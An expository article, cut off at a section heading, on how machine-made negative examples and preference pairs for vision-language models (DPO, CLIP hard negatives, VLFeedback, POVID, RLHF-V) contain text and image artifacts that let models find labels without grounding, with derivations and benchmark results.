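# Artifacts and Language Priors in the Negative Examples Used to Train Vision-Language Models

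## What a negative example is meant to teach

A vision-language model is a neural network that processes images together with text. Some of these models generate text, such as an answer to a question about a photograph. Others only score how well a text fits an image; the best known is CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021. Developers often train both kinds on examples that pair a correct item with an incorrect one. The incorrect item, called the negative, may be a response, a caption or an image, and is usually machine-generated.

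A negative example is meant to make the model compare text with image. But machine-made negatives often differ from the correct items in length, style or plausibility, or carry faint marks of the image generator that produced them. Researchers call such a difference an artifact when it predicts the label, and they call a rule that gets the labels right without the intended comparison a shortcut. A model that has learned a shortcut can do very well in training and still have learned little about comparing text with images.

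*HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a vision-language model that generates text. A vision encoder turns the image into numerical features, a projector maps those features into the form in which a language model receives words, and a language decoder produces the answer piece by piece. The decoder's training on text gives it statistical expectations, called a language prior, so that "sink" becomes likely once "kitchen" has appeared. To show this effect, Yang and colleagues masked objects out of photographs, had models describe each result ten times, and kept the photographs for which a model mentioned the missing object in at least five descriptions. About 800 photographs misled every model they tried. The rest of each scene was still visible, so the expectation came partly from the image. Even so, when the models mentioned the missing object they lacked visual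 grounding, meaning that they did not base that part of the answer on what the image showed.

### Preference pairs and the DPO loss

Preference pairs are one remedy. A preference pair holds two candidates for the same input, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual way to collect them for text models, which is to sample two responses to a prompt and ask people which is better. They then rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden numerical reward, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards. With an image in the input, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, write it, the model becomes

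$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid m, x) = \frac{e^{r(m,x,y_w)}}{e^{r(m,x,y_w)} + e^{r(m,x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(m,x,y_w) - r(m,x,y_l)\big).$$

$m$ is the image, $x$ the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen ("winning") response, $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one and $r$ the reward. The left side is the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$. The logistic function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half because $\sigma(0) = 1/2$.

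A developer can fit a separate network, a reward model, to such judgements and then train the main model to earn high rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate network. Its derivation starts from a known result about maximising reward while paying a penalty for drifting away from a starting model. The best policy, meaning the model regarded as a probability distribution over responses, is then

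$$\pi^*(y \mid m,x) = \frac{1}{Z(m,x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid m,x)\, \exp\!\big(r(m,x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. $Z(m,x)$, the partition function, is a sum over all possible responses that makes the probabilities add up to one. It is far too expensive to compute. But solving the equation for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(m,x)$, and $Z$ depends only on the image and the prompt. Both responses in a pair share these, so $Z$ cancels in the subtraction. What is left is the DPO loss:

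$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid m,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid m,x)}\right)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\theta$ its parameters and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over the dataset. Before the first update $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693 per pair. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen response while halving that of the rejected one. The loss drops to about 0.626.

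The loss falls by the same amount whichever feature of the responses widened the margin between them. If the rejected responses in a dataset tend to be longer, the model can lower the loss just by making long responses less probable. Both terms in the subtraction are conditioned on the same image, but neither has to depend on it. The gradient adds to the problem. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's weight in an update is $\sigma(\hat r_l - \hat r_w)$, where $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are the $\beta \log$ terms of the preferred and rejected responses. The weight shrinks as the model ranks the pair correctly by a wider margin. Pairs that a shortcut already ranks correctly therefore contribute less and less to training, and the model loses whatever it might have learned from them about the image.

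### Fixing the response and varying the image

Wang and colleagues, who found that a model did about as well on a hallucination test after training on pairs stripped of their images, added a second loss in which only the image differs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{img}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m,x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid m',x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid m',x)}\right)\right].$$

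With an image negative, the same response $y_w$ appears on both sides of the comparison. It fits the image $m$ and fits the image negative $m'$ less well or not at all. Favoring certain wording regardless of the image does not reduce the loss, because if training raises the probability of $y_w$ by the same factor under both images, the factor cancels.

The derivation is no longer exact, however. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, point out that $Z(m,x)$ and $Z(m',x)$ differ, so an exact loss would have the extra term $\beta \log\,[Z(m,x)/Z(m',x)]$ inside $\sigma$. Omitting it shifts every training example by an unknown amount. Their method puts both images into one input with an instruction to respond to the first or the second, so both sides share a partition function again. The approximate loss is still useful in practice. The 3-billion-parameter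 model of Wang and colleagues, trained with this loss and a further term that keeps the chosen response from losing probability, scored 2.96 out of 6 on MMHalBench, a test of hallucination. Ordinary DPO on the same data gave 2.28.

### Contrastive training and hard negatives

CLIP has no decoder. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which outputs a vector, and the similarity of two vectors serves as the score for how well image and text fit. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For a batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the similarity of the $N$ real pairings and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ incorrect ones. Their batches held 32,768 pairs, which makes more than a billion incorrect pairings at every step. In notation close to that of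 *DiffCLIP* (2025), a later variant, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{S_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{S_{ii}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{S_{ji}}}\right].$$

$S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity between image $i$ and text $j$, divided by a temperature $\tau$ that controls how sharply the loss separates high scores from low ones. The first fraction compares one image with all the texts, and the second compares one text with all the images.

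Every caption in the batch is right for its own image and wrong for the other $N-1$, so neither the caption nor the image alone carries any information about the label. But random negatives are easy. A model needs only the nouns to reject a caption about a train for a photograph of a beach. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) shuffled the words of the captions in two standard retrieval datasets and found that most models still matched captions to images nearly as well as before. For one photograph, BLIP, another vision-language model, gave 81% probability to "the grass is eating the horse" over "the horse is eating the grass". Later models still have this problem. According to *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP-type models typically cannot separate "a dog on the grass" from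 "a dog not on the grass", largely because training data seldom contain the contrast.

A hard negative supplies the contrast because it differs from the positive in only one or a few details. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on batches that included real captions with their words swapped and additional, similar photographs. Accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on their test of relations between objects, and from 62% to 71% on their test of attributes. But unlike the real captions, the swapped ones match no image, so they are wrong every time they occur, and a model could learn to reject them from the text alone.

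That makes the gains harder to interpret. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) added hard positives to the evaluation, which are captions reworded so that they still fit the image. CLIP's performance fell by 12.9%, while the performance of versions fine-tuned on hard negatives fell by up to 38.7%. This would be expected if fine-tuning had partly taught the models to treat altered captions as wrong.

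### How developers make negatives

Developers of generative and contrastive models draw on much the same stock of methods.

- A sampled weaker response. One or more models answer the same question and a judge ranks the answers. Silkie, the dataset from which Wang and colleagues took their pairs, holds 80,000 preferences over the output of 12 models. The gap between the responses can be enormous: at the easiest level of *S2H-DPO* (2026), the rejected response has nothing to do with the target image. Yang and colleagues keep it small. Their two responses are identical up to one sentence, where the rejected response names an object that an automatic detector cannot find.
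- A response with an error inserted. Deng and colleagues rewrite the chosen response as little as possible, so that its style survives and a single detail becomes false.
- A rewritten caption, the equivalent for models like CLIP. In one example from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, a horse eats grass while a zebra drinks water, and the two animals trade places.
- A corrupted image. Wang and colleagues got their best results from a random crop of less than 20% of the original; other developers add noise.
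- A generated image. A text-to-image model draws a scene from a description with one detail changed. Deng and colleagues object that no description covers the whole background, so the lighting, the style and the surrounding objects change too.
- An edited image. Here a model plans one local change and an editing model applies it to the original photograph. Deng and colleagues made 19,453 examples this way. In 10,632 of them the edit changes an attribute such as colour, in 7,993 the presence of an object, and in only 828 a relation between objects.

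Developers can also search a collection for a similar photograph, which avoids the artifacts that image generators leave. But the retrieved image may be a false negative. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026), which concerns models for very large slide images, notes that the right answer for a retrieved image may be the same as for the original.

### Where a model can find the label

A model may be able to identify any of these negatives from the text alone, from the image alone, or only by checking whether the two match. Only checking the match requires grounding. The text alone is enough when rejected responses are longer, clumsier or less plausible than chosen ones. The cue can also come from what the text says rather than how it was produced. A caption saying that grass is eating a horse is false of practically every photograph, so a model can reject it using a language prior. The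 image alone is enough when every negative image is a crop or shows the texture of a particular generator.

Take two photographs and two captions.

| | "A dog is on the sofa" | "A cat is on the sofa" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog on a sofa | right | wrong |
| Photograph of a cat on a sofa | wrong | right |

Suppose a developer starts with only the dog photograph and has a machine swap the animal in the caption. The training data then consist of only the top row. A blind model, which receives the text without the image, can get every pair right by learning to reject the caption that mentions a cat. For the cat photograph, the same rule wrongly picks the dog caption.

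The left-hand column corresponds to the image-contrast loss, which compares one caption with two photographs. A rule based only on text can't help, because the caption is the same for both. An image-only model can still succeed by preferring dogs. If the cat picture was made with an editing program, the model can also succeed by rejecting signs of editing, without recognising either animal.

When two captions are each paired with both of two photographs, a rule that depends only on the caption gives the same answer for either photograph, so it is right for exactly two of the four pairings. A rule that depends only on the photograph does no better. Adding a score for the caption to a score for the photograph does not help either. The two correct pairings together contain each caption and each photograph once, and so do the two incorrect ones. Their totals are therefore equal, so the correct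 pairings cannot both score higher than the incorrect ones. The model has to compare the caption with the photograph. *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* (2025) trains on these arrangements, known as symmetric pairs.

Even then, the comparison covers only what varies, so a model could fill in the whole table correctly without detecting the sofa. *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes a related point about image negatives, that a single negative showing a green apple might train a model to reject green but still accept a pear. The paper therefore uses several different negatives for each example.

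### Precedents in language inference and visual question answering

Researchers had already found this fault in text-only data. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers saw a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67% of SNLI correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a more varied successor, it reached about 53%, compared with 35%.

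The workers had relied on easy devices, such as using "nobody" to write a contradiction or deleting words to write a sentence that follows from the original. The word "cat" also pointed to contradiction, and Gururangan and colleagues suggest this was probably because so many of the source photographs showed dogs. This is the pattern in the top row of the sofa table, found in a real dataset. Models given both sentences relied on the same cues. The best of three scored 86.5% overall but 72.7% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got wrong, though some of those may be hard for other reasons too.

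Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets, and their classifier beat the baseline of always guessing the most common label on six. The dataset closest to today's hard negatives is FN+, whose hypotheses were made by automatic word replacement. Few single words indicated the label there, but grammar did. In samples of 50, 88% of the hypotheses that the classifier correctly labelled as following from the premise were grammatical, against 20% of those it correctly labelled as not following. On the other four datasets the classifier did no better than the baseline, so the fault is common but avoidable. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports high hypothesis-only accuracy on machine-written data too, so having a language model write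 the hypotheses does not avoid the fault.

In visual question answering, the missing input was the image. People had written the questions for the first VQA dataset while looking at the photograph, and they mostly asked about things they could see. As a result, answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time. To counter this, Goyal, Khot and colleagues built a second version, VQA v2, described in *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016). For each photograph, question and answer, they showed workers 24 similar photographs and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. They argue that answers have to vary for each question, because a model trained on answers balanced only across the whole dataset can still exploit the link between a question's wording and its usual answer.

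A language-only model trained on the original data fell from 48% accuracy to 41% on the balanced version, and the best model with access to the images fell from 60% to 54%. The balance was incomplete because workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions (photographs of bananas that are not yellow, for example, are scarce), and in about 9% of cases the new photograph turned out to have the old answer. A model without the image must also get one question wrong in each properly balanced pair, but it can still get the other right. After training on the full balanced set, the language-only model still scored 43%, compared with 24% for always answering "yes".

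## Rejected text that can be recognised without the image

Programs generate most hard-negative captions by editing true ones, and many of the results are odd enough to reject without the image. The best-documented cases are in compositionality benchmarks, which test whether a model like CLIP is sensitive to how the words of a caption fit together. Given an image, the model must pick the real caption over one or more altered versions. Developers also create training negatives with the same methods, and sometimes with the same code.

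### What editing does to a caption

ARO, a benchmark by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, contains swaps like the one that exchanges horse and grass. For two of its parts, COCO Order and Flickr30k Order, a program reordered the words of each real caption in four systematic ways, and a model had to pick the original from the five versions. *SUGARCREPE* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collects some of ARO's altered captions, including the swapped caption "a gray bathtub is looking at a white cat" and the shuffled caption "books the looking at people are".

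*VL-CheckList* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) sorts what a model has to recognise into objects, attributes and relations. Its negatives replace one such element with another, producing texts such as "Sheep is hardwood", "Empty zebras" and "The bush speaking in the garden".

Ma, Hong and colleagues (2022) chose replacement words more carefully in *CREPE*. They started from Visual Genome, a collection of images whose annotators had listed the objects, attributes and relations in each scene. Such lists are never complete, so if a dog is white and furry but the annotators noted only "white", replacing "white" with "furry" gives a caption that is still true. Ma and colleagues therefore used WordNet, a database of word meanings, to find replacements that were either opposites (a black dog) or words from the same broad category (a pink dog). They used one language model, BERT, to pick the most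 sensible replacements and another, RoBERTa, to screen out faulty swaps. Even so, the benchmark contains awkward captions such as "olives and grape inside a plate" and "a hair wearing a necklace, with her lady on a table".

Developers need negative captions that are certainly false, and the pink dog is a safe choice because hardly any dog is pink. For the same reason, a model can reject the caption without seeing the image. More plausible replacements are harder to reject this way, but they may leave the caption true. For example, if a program changes "child" to "girl" in the caption of a photograph of a man and a child on a sofa, the caption may well still be true. Hsieh and colleagues, who give this example, had to remove such cases by hand.

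More generally, edited captions tend to be odd because the originals describe scenes that happened, most of them ordinary. An edit that ignores meaning will usually turn a common scene into a rarer one, or into one that can't exist.

### Plausibility and grammar models against CLIP

Hsieh and colleagues measured the extent of these flaws using two models that never receive an image. Vera estimates how plausible a statement is as common sense, and the other model scores grammatical correctness. The researchers had each model pick the caption it scored higher, then compared the results with those of 17 CLIP models.

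| Task | Better blind model (%) | Best of 17 CLIP models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CREPE, replaced element | 43.7 | 27.6 |
| CREPE, swap | 70.8 | 32.7 |
| CREPE, negation | 66.2 | 31.3 |
| ARO, relations | 61.7 | 53.9 |
| ARO, attributes | 82.6 | 63.4 |
| ARO, COCO Order | 74.3 | 44.9 |
| ARO, Flickr30k Order | 76.3 | 52.5 |
| VL-CheckList, objects | 82.5 | 87.9 |
| VL-CheckList, attributes | 74.0 | 70.4 |
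| VL-CheckList, relations | 85.7 | 77.0 |

A blind model beat CLIP on nine of the ten tasks. Of those nine, the grammar model did better on the two sets of shuffled captions, where the errors are in word order, and Vera did better on the other seven. The exception was object replacement, where swapping one noun for another often leaves a sensible caption, and CLIP is good at nouns.

CLIP had evidently not learned these cues, or it would have scored higher. It trained on real captions, each of them right for one image in the batch, so the cues did not help it tell right captions from wrong ones. They do help a model that trains on edited captions. Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on negated captions made with CREPE's code, which inserts "no" or "not" and produces captions like "a door with panes not in a room". The model scored 99.5% on negated test captions, compared with 61% after ordinary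 fine-tuning. On their own benchmark, which leaves out negation because the keyword alone reveals the label, no category improved by more than 0.3 points. The fine-tuned model had probably learned little beyond rejecting captions that contain "no" or "not".

### Fluent negatives and likelihood scores

To remedy this, Hsieh and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write fluent, sensible false captions for their benchmark, SugarCrepe. From "two adult bears play fight in the water", the older rule-based method had produced bears fighting in soda, while ChatGPT put a flock of ducks in the water instead. When a human rater compared 100 swapped captions from each method, ChatGPT's made more sense in 68 cases and the rule-based ones in 4. Hsieh and colleagues then kept only a subset in which the scores of Vera and the grammar model no longer indicated which caption was right. Both models' accuracy fell to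 about 50%, the same as guessing between two captions.

Other blind models still did well. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, audited 17 benchmarks, SugarCrepe among them. Their simplest method uses the language model LLaMA2-13B, which assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it. For a caption of $n$ tokens, $w_1$ to $w_n$, they computed two scores:

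$$L_{\text{unnorm}} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \log p(w_k \mid w_{<k}), \qquad L_{\text{norm}} = \frac{L_{\text{unnorm}}}{n},$$

where $w_{<k}$ stands for all the tokens before $w_k$.

The blind guess is the caption with the higher score. The unnormalised score favours short captions because every token adds a negative number to the sum. The normalised score averages over tokens, which removes the direct penalty for length, so it mostly measures plausibility.

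The unnormalised and normalised scores can favour different captions. Suppose a true caption has ten tokens that average −3, for a total of −30, and a negative adds "and a robot toy", counted as four tokens that average −2. The negative's total drops to −38, so the true caption has the higher unnormalised score, but its average rises to about −2.7, which gives the negative the higher normalised score.

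Udandarao and colleagues also trained small captioning models, some on images with captions and some on captions alone. They then showed the models only the two captions from each SugarCrepe example. They had trained several versions further on captions from COCO, the photo collection that supplies SugarCrepe's true captions. The last column below shows the version with the best average.

| SugarCrepe subset | CLIP (%) | LLaMA, normalised (%) | LLaMA, unnormalised (%) | Best blind captioner (%) |
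|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added attribute | 68.2 | 51.6 | 93.6 | 99.3 |
| Added object | 77.2 | 16.3 | 92.0 | 97.8 |
| Replaced attribute | 80.0 | 55.3 | 59.0 | 74.0 |
| Replaced relation | 69.2 | 63.6 | 67.4 | 81.6 |
| Replaced object | 90.9 | 43.2 | 46.3 | 71.6 |
| Swapped attributes | 64.0 | 71.5 | 69.5 | 78.4 |
| Swapped objects | 61.4 | 65.9 | 68.7 | 74.4 |
| Average | 72.9 | 52.5 | 70.9 | 82.4 |

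The further a blind score is from 50%, in either direction, the more easily the false captions can be recognised without the image. The lowest score in the table, 16.3%, is therefore a problem for the benchmark. With two captions to choose from, reversing a rule that is right 16.3% of the time gives one that is right 83.7% of the time. The arithmetic above suggests why the score is so low. Adding an object lengthens the caption with fairly predictable words, which tends to raise the average per token, so the false caption usually scores higher. A model in training has the labels and will learn to reverse the rule.

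Averaging over subsets can hide how easily rejected text can be recognised without the image. The normalised LLaMA score averages 52.5% over the seven subsets, which is close to chance. Reversing the rule on the two subsets where it falls below 50% raises the average to 64.1%.

The best blind captioner, which is not given the image, averaged 82.4%, compared with 72.9% for CLIP, but most of that lead comes from the two subsets with added words. Over the other five, the averages are 76.0% and 73.1%. This CLIP model is also a small one from 2021. The best of the 17 CLIP models that Hsieh and colleagues tested has 2.5 billion parameters and averages 81.9% on the same seven subsets, about the same as the best blind captioner.

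Extra training on COCO captions raised the captioner's average score from 79.0% to 82.4%, and its score on replaced objects from 58.5% to 71.6%. The true captions are in the style of COCO's human writers and the false ones contain ChatGPT's changes, so familiarity with that style helps to tell them apart. Images contributed almost nothing, since a captioner trained on text alone reached 82.3%.

### VALSE, VL-CheckList and the newest benchmarks

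*VALSE* (2021), a benchmark organised by linguistic phenomenon, was designed with plausibility in mind and compared the perplexity of each true caption with that of its altered version. Perplexity is $e^{-L_{\text{norm}}}$, so this comparison is equivalent to the normalised test. In the audit by Udandarao and colleagues, LLaMA averaged 65.4% on VALSE with the normalised score, slightly more than CLIP's 64.0%.

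The results vary by type of edit. When two participants in an action traded places, LLaMA's unnormalised score was right 88.6% of the time and CLIP 68.6%. On one set of captions with small numbers, no blind model exceeded 51%, while CLIP reached 62.5%, which makes sense, since "three dogs" and "four dogs" are about equally plausible. But on another set of counting captions, LLaMA reached 68%. On VL-CheckList, the best blind captioner averaged 79.2% and CLIP 71.6%. CLIP again led on objects, but on relations it scored 64.1% to the captioner's 87.8%.

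Developers of recent benchmarks expect models to try to solve them without the image. *Auto-Comp* (2026) uses a program to assemble both the true and the negative captions, so that swapping two elements leaves length and structure unchanged, and uses a text-only language model as a check. Equal length makes the normalised and unnormalised scores agree, but it does not by itself make the captions equally plausible. SugarCrepe's swapped captions keep roughly their original length, and LLaMA still got about 70% of the swapped attributes right. *Where Does Composition Break?* (2026) replaces one element per caption and keeps only negatives about as likely as the true caption. It found that the text could still favour one side, so it balanced the data further with three text-only models.

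### How three preference datasets get their rejected responses

Responses from generative models are longer than captions, so they can contain more such differences. Three widely used datasets obtain their rejected responses in different ways.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *VLFeedback*, built preference pairs from the responses of different models. Their dataset, used to train the model Silkie, contains 82,400 instructions and 399,400 preference pairs. For each instruction, they drew at least four models at random from a pool of 12 and had GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model of the time, rate the responses for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethical considerations. The response with the higher average rating in each pair was the chosen one, and they discarded ties.

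A rejected response in VLFeedback is therefore usually the work of a weaker model. GPT-4V was one of the 12 models it rated, and it gave itself an average of 4.70, compared with 2.35 for the lowest-ranked model. Anyone who recognises GPT-4V's style can guess many of the labels. Its ratings for visual faithfulness closely followed those for helpfulness, and Li, Xie and colleagues suspect that responses that seemed helpful were judged more faithful as a result. They acknowledge that GPT-4V may favour wordy but inaccurate responses. However, it agreed with human annotators on 76% of 200 comparisons, as often as the humans agreed with one another.

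They also tested two simpler ways of labelling the responses. One always marked the longest response as chosen, and the other always marked GPT-4V's. The base model scored 1439 on the perception part of MME, a general test of vision-language models. Training on the real labels raised the score to 1540, but training on the length labels lowered it to 1334 and training on the GPT-4V labels lowered it to 1210. So the real labels contain useful information beyond length and authorship, though the comparison doesn't show how much of that information concerns the image.

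Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, present POVID, which starts from a correct answer and damages it. They sampled 17,000 examples from the training data of LLaVA, an open vision-language model, and kept the existing answers as the chosen responses. GPT-4V then wrote the rejected ones. For image descriptions, the prompt asked for a text with the same main meaning but with errors, such as

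- objects that often appear in such scenes but are absent from this image,
- wrong numbers or wrong relations between things,
- changed attributes, for example colours.

In one example, two men are in a small boat and one of them is watching television. The rejected description says that they have fishing poles and that both are watching the television. It ends by mentioning the poles again and adding that the men are having a relaxing day. For questions that need reasoning, GPT-4V inserted errors into the reasoning and changed the conclusion where necessary.

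Zhou and colleagues add a second kind of rejected response in a later stage of training. They blur the image with noise and record the model's most probable token at each position, given the preceding words of the correct answer. When the image is degraded, the model relies on which words usually occur together. After "knife", it may assign a higher probability to "fork" than to "plate", although the photograph shows a plate. The rejected word can therefore be the more predictable one, so a model without the image would have to learn to reject the obvious continuation. The same reversal produced the 16.3%.

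In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), human annotators instead repair a model's faulty answers by correcting the passages that don't match the image. The corrected text becomes the chosen response. The original data cover 1,400 prompts. The corrected responses average 64.4 words, with 2.65 corrected passages each. Objects account for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20% and numbers for 17%.

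Yu and colleagues had thought about shortcuts. They write the difference between a chosen and a rejected response as

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n,$$

where $Y_p$ is the behaviour people really prefer, $Y_s$ is a shallow bias, such as certain words turning up more often in chosen responses, and $Y_n$ is random variation in phrasing. Ranking two independently written answers mixes all three. Correcting only the wrong passages, they argue, excludes $Y_s$ and $Y_n$. The argument is sensible as far as the unchanged passages go, because those are identical on both sides and cannot favour either. But nothing in it ensures that the corrected passages differ from the originals only in being true.

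### Reward models that never see the image

Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, tested all three datasets. They turned InternVL2-8B, an open vision-language model, into a reward model by replacing its output layer with one that produces a single score. After training it, they counted how often it scored the chosen response higher than the rejected one. They then repeated the experiment with the images removed from training, testing or both. The test examples came from the same dataset as the training examples but shared no images with them.

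| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback (%) | POVID (%) | RLHF-V (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| no | no | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| no | yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| yes | no | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

Guessing would give 50%. When trained and tested without images, the reward model scored 1.7 points lower on VLFeedback, 0.5 lower on POVID and 1.5 lower on RLHF-V. The POVID and RLHF-V test sets have 400 pairs each, so the last two differences are two pairs and six pairs. The models in the bottom row were trained with images and tested without them. Their accuracy was 2.8 points lower on average, but they still got most pairs right, so they too had learned to judge largely by the text.

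The reward model may be bad at using images, since Li, Wen and colleagues kept its vision encoder frozen. A better model might gain more from the images on VLFeedback and RLHF-V, where the model still gets about 13% of the pairs wrong. However, accuracy within the same dataset stayed stable when they cut each image into more pieces to show finer detail. On POVID, the text-only score is already 99.5%, so images could raise accuracy by at most half a percentage point.

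The POVID result also matters for DPO because DPO gives little weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin. A model that picks up the textual cue early will soon learn very little from the rest of the data.

The RLHF-V result is the more surprising one because the dataset was built carefully. Li, Wen and colleagues used a larger version of it, with 5,265 training instructions. Something like $Y_s$ remained after the corrections, but their experiment does not isolate the cause. A blind reward model may be detecting authorship, since in the passages that differ, a person wrote the chosen version and a model wrote the rejected one. It may also be that models repeat the same mistakes, so the reward model learns which phrases people tend to correct.

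### Length and irrelevant detail

Length is an obvious cue to suspect. Li, Wen and colleagues found that the chosen response is the longer one in 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs, 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs and 31.5% of POVID pairs. Picking the longer response would therefore be correct for about two thirds of RLHF-V pairs. The rule has to be reversed for POVID, because the inserted errors tend to lengthen the text.

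To see how much of the text-only accuracy comes from length, they removed test pairs until the chosen response was longer as often as it was shorter, so that preferring long or short responses would do no better than guessing. The accuracy of the text-only models fell only slightly and remained high on all three datasets, so most of what these models had learned must be something other than length.

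Li, Wen and colleagues identified one such cue in POVID. When GPT-4V inserts an error into a good answer, it often adds description that is irrelevant to the question. The reward model learns to treat irrelevant description as a sign of the rejected response, which works for nearly every pair in the dataset without checking whether the description is true. They then slightly reworded both responses in one pair, keeping the chosen response correct. Both the text-only model and the model with images failed to score the chosen response higher. One altered example can't show how often this happens, but it does show that the model with images was not using the image to answer a question that the image could have answered.

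Li, Wen and colleagues doubt that developers can remove such cues during annotation, because large datasets contain many that people do not notice. The length-balanced test gives this view some support, since removing the most obvious cue changed little.

### Are some text cues legitimate?

A defender of these datasets can reply that a good judge *should* use the text, because real hallucinations follow patterns. Zhou and colleagues chose their types of error because vision-language models invent objects that often occur together, and kitchens without sinks led to the same kind of mistake in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. If invented fishing poles are a typical error, a reward model that gives lower scores to text mentioning fishing poles has learned something true about the models it will judge.

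Probability theory supports part of this reply. For a statement $t$ about an image $m$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{P(\text{true} \mid t, m)}{P(\text{false} \mid t, m)} = \log\frac{P(\text{true} \mid t)}{P(\text{false} \mid t)} + \log\frac{P(m \mid t, \text{true})}{P(m \mid t, \text{false})}.$$

The first term on the right is what the text alone suggests, and the second is the evidence from the image. An ideal judge adds the two and would judge less well without the first. Some preferences also have little to do with the image. A helpful response answers the question, and an unsafe one can often be recognised from its wording. VLFeedback's labels average three ratings, only one of which specifically measures agreement with the image, so a fairly high text-only score is expected there and partly justified.

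But the first term has to be right for the situations in which the model will be used, and in these datasets it depends heavily on how the pairs were made. Length is the clearest case. A longer response is more likely to be the rejected one in POVID but the chosen one in RLHF-V, although both datasets are meant to teach a model to describe images faithfully. These opposite patterns cannot both be true of hallucination in general. Consistent with this, Li, Wen and colleagues found that the text-only rules often fail on other datasets.

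The first term, which depends on the text alone, can also become too strong. If a judge's confidence matched its text-only accuracy of 99.5% on POVID, it would start with odds of 199 to 1 in favour of one verdict. The image would have to be more than 199 times as probable under the opposite verdict to overturn those odds. At RLHF-V's 85.5%, the odds are about 6 to 1, which clear visual evidence could easily outweigh.

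The argument from typical errors has a further weakness. Models often hallucinate typical objects because these objects often appear together, so a statement that mentions one is also quite likely to be true. Most kitchens, for example, have a sink. In POVID, however, any typical object that GPT-4V adds is absent from the image by design. A reward model that learns from such pairs to penalise typical objects will also penalise correct descriptions of ordinary scenes, unless it uses the image as well.

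POVID's results fit either reading. Zhou and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on the GPT-4V errors alone and measured hallucination in two ways. CHAIR compares the objects mentioned in a free description with those in the image, and its sentence-level error rate fell from 66.8 to 39.6, a large and useful improvement. POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether particular objects are present, and the score there rose from 85.90 to 86.04. A model can improve on CHAIR by mentioning fewer doubtful objects, which it could learn from text alone. That habit helps little on POPE, because the questions already name the objects.

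## Rejected images that can be recognised without the text

When the negative is an image, a model cannot identify it from the wording, but the two images were produced differently. The correct image is usually an untouched photograph, while the negative has been altered or generated with a cropping tool, a noise generator or an image model. If every negative in a dataset was produced the same way, a model can learn to recognise negatives without reading the text.

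### Crops, noise and masks

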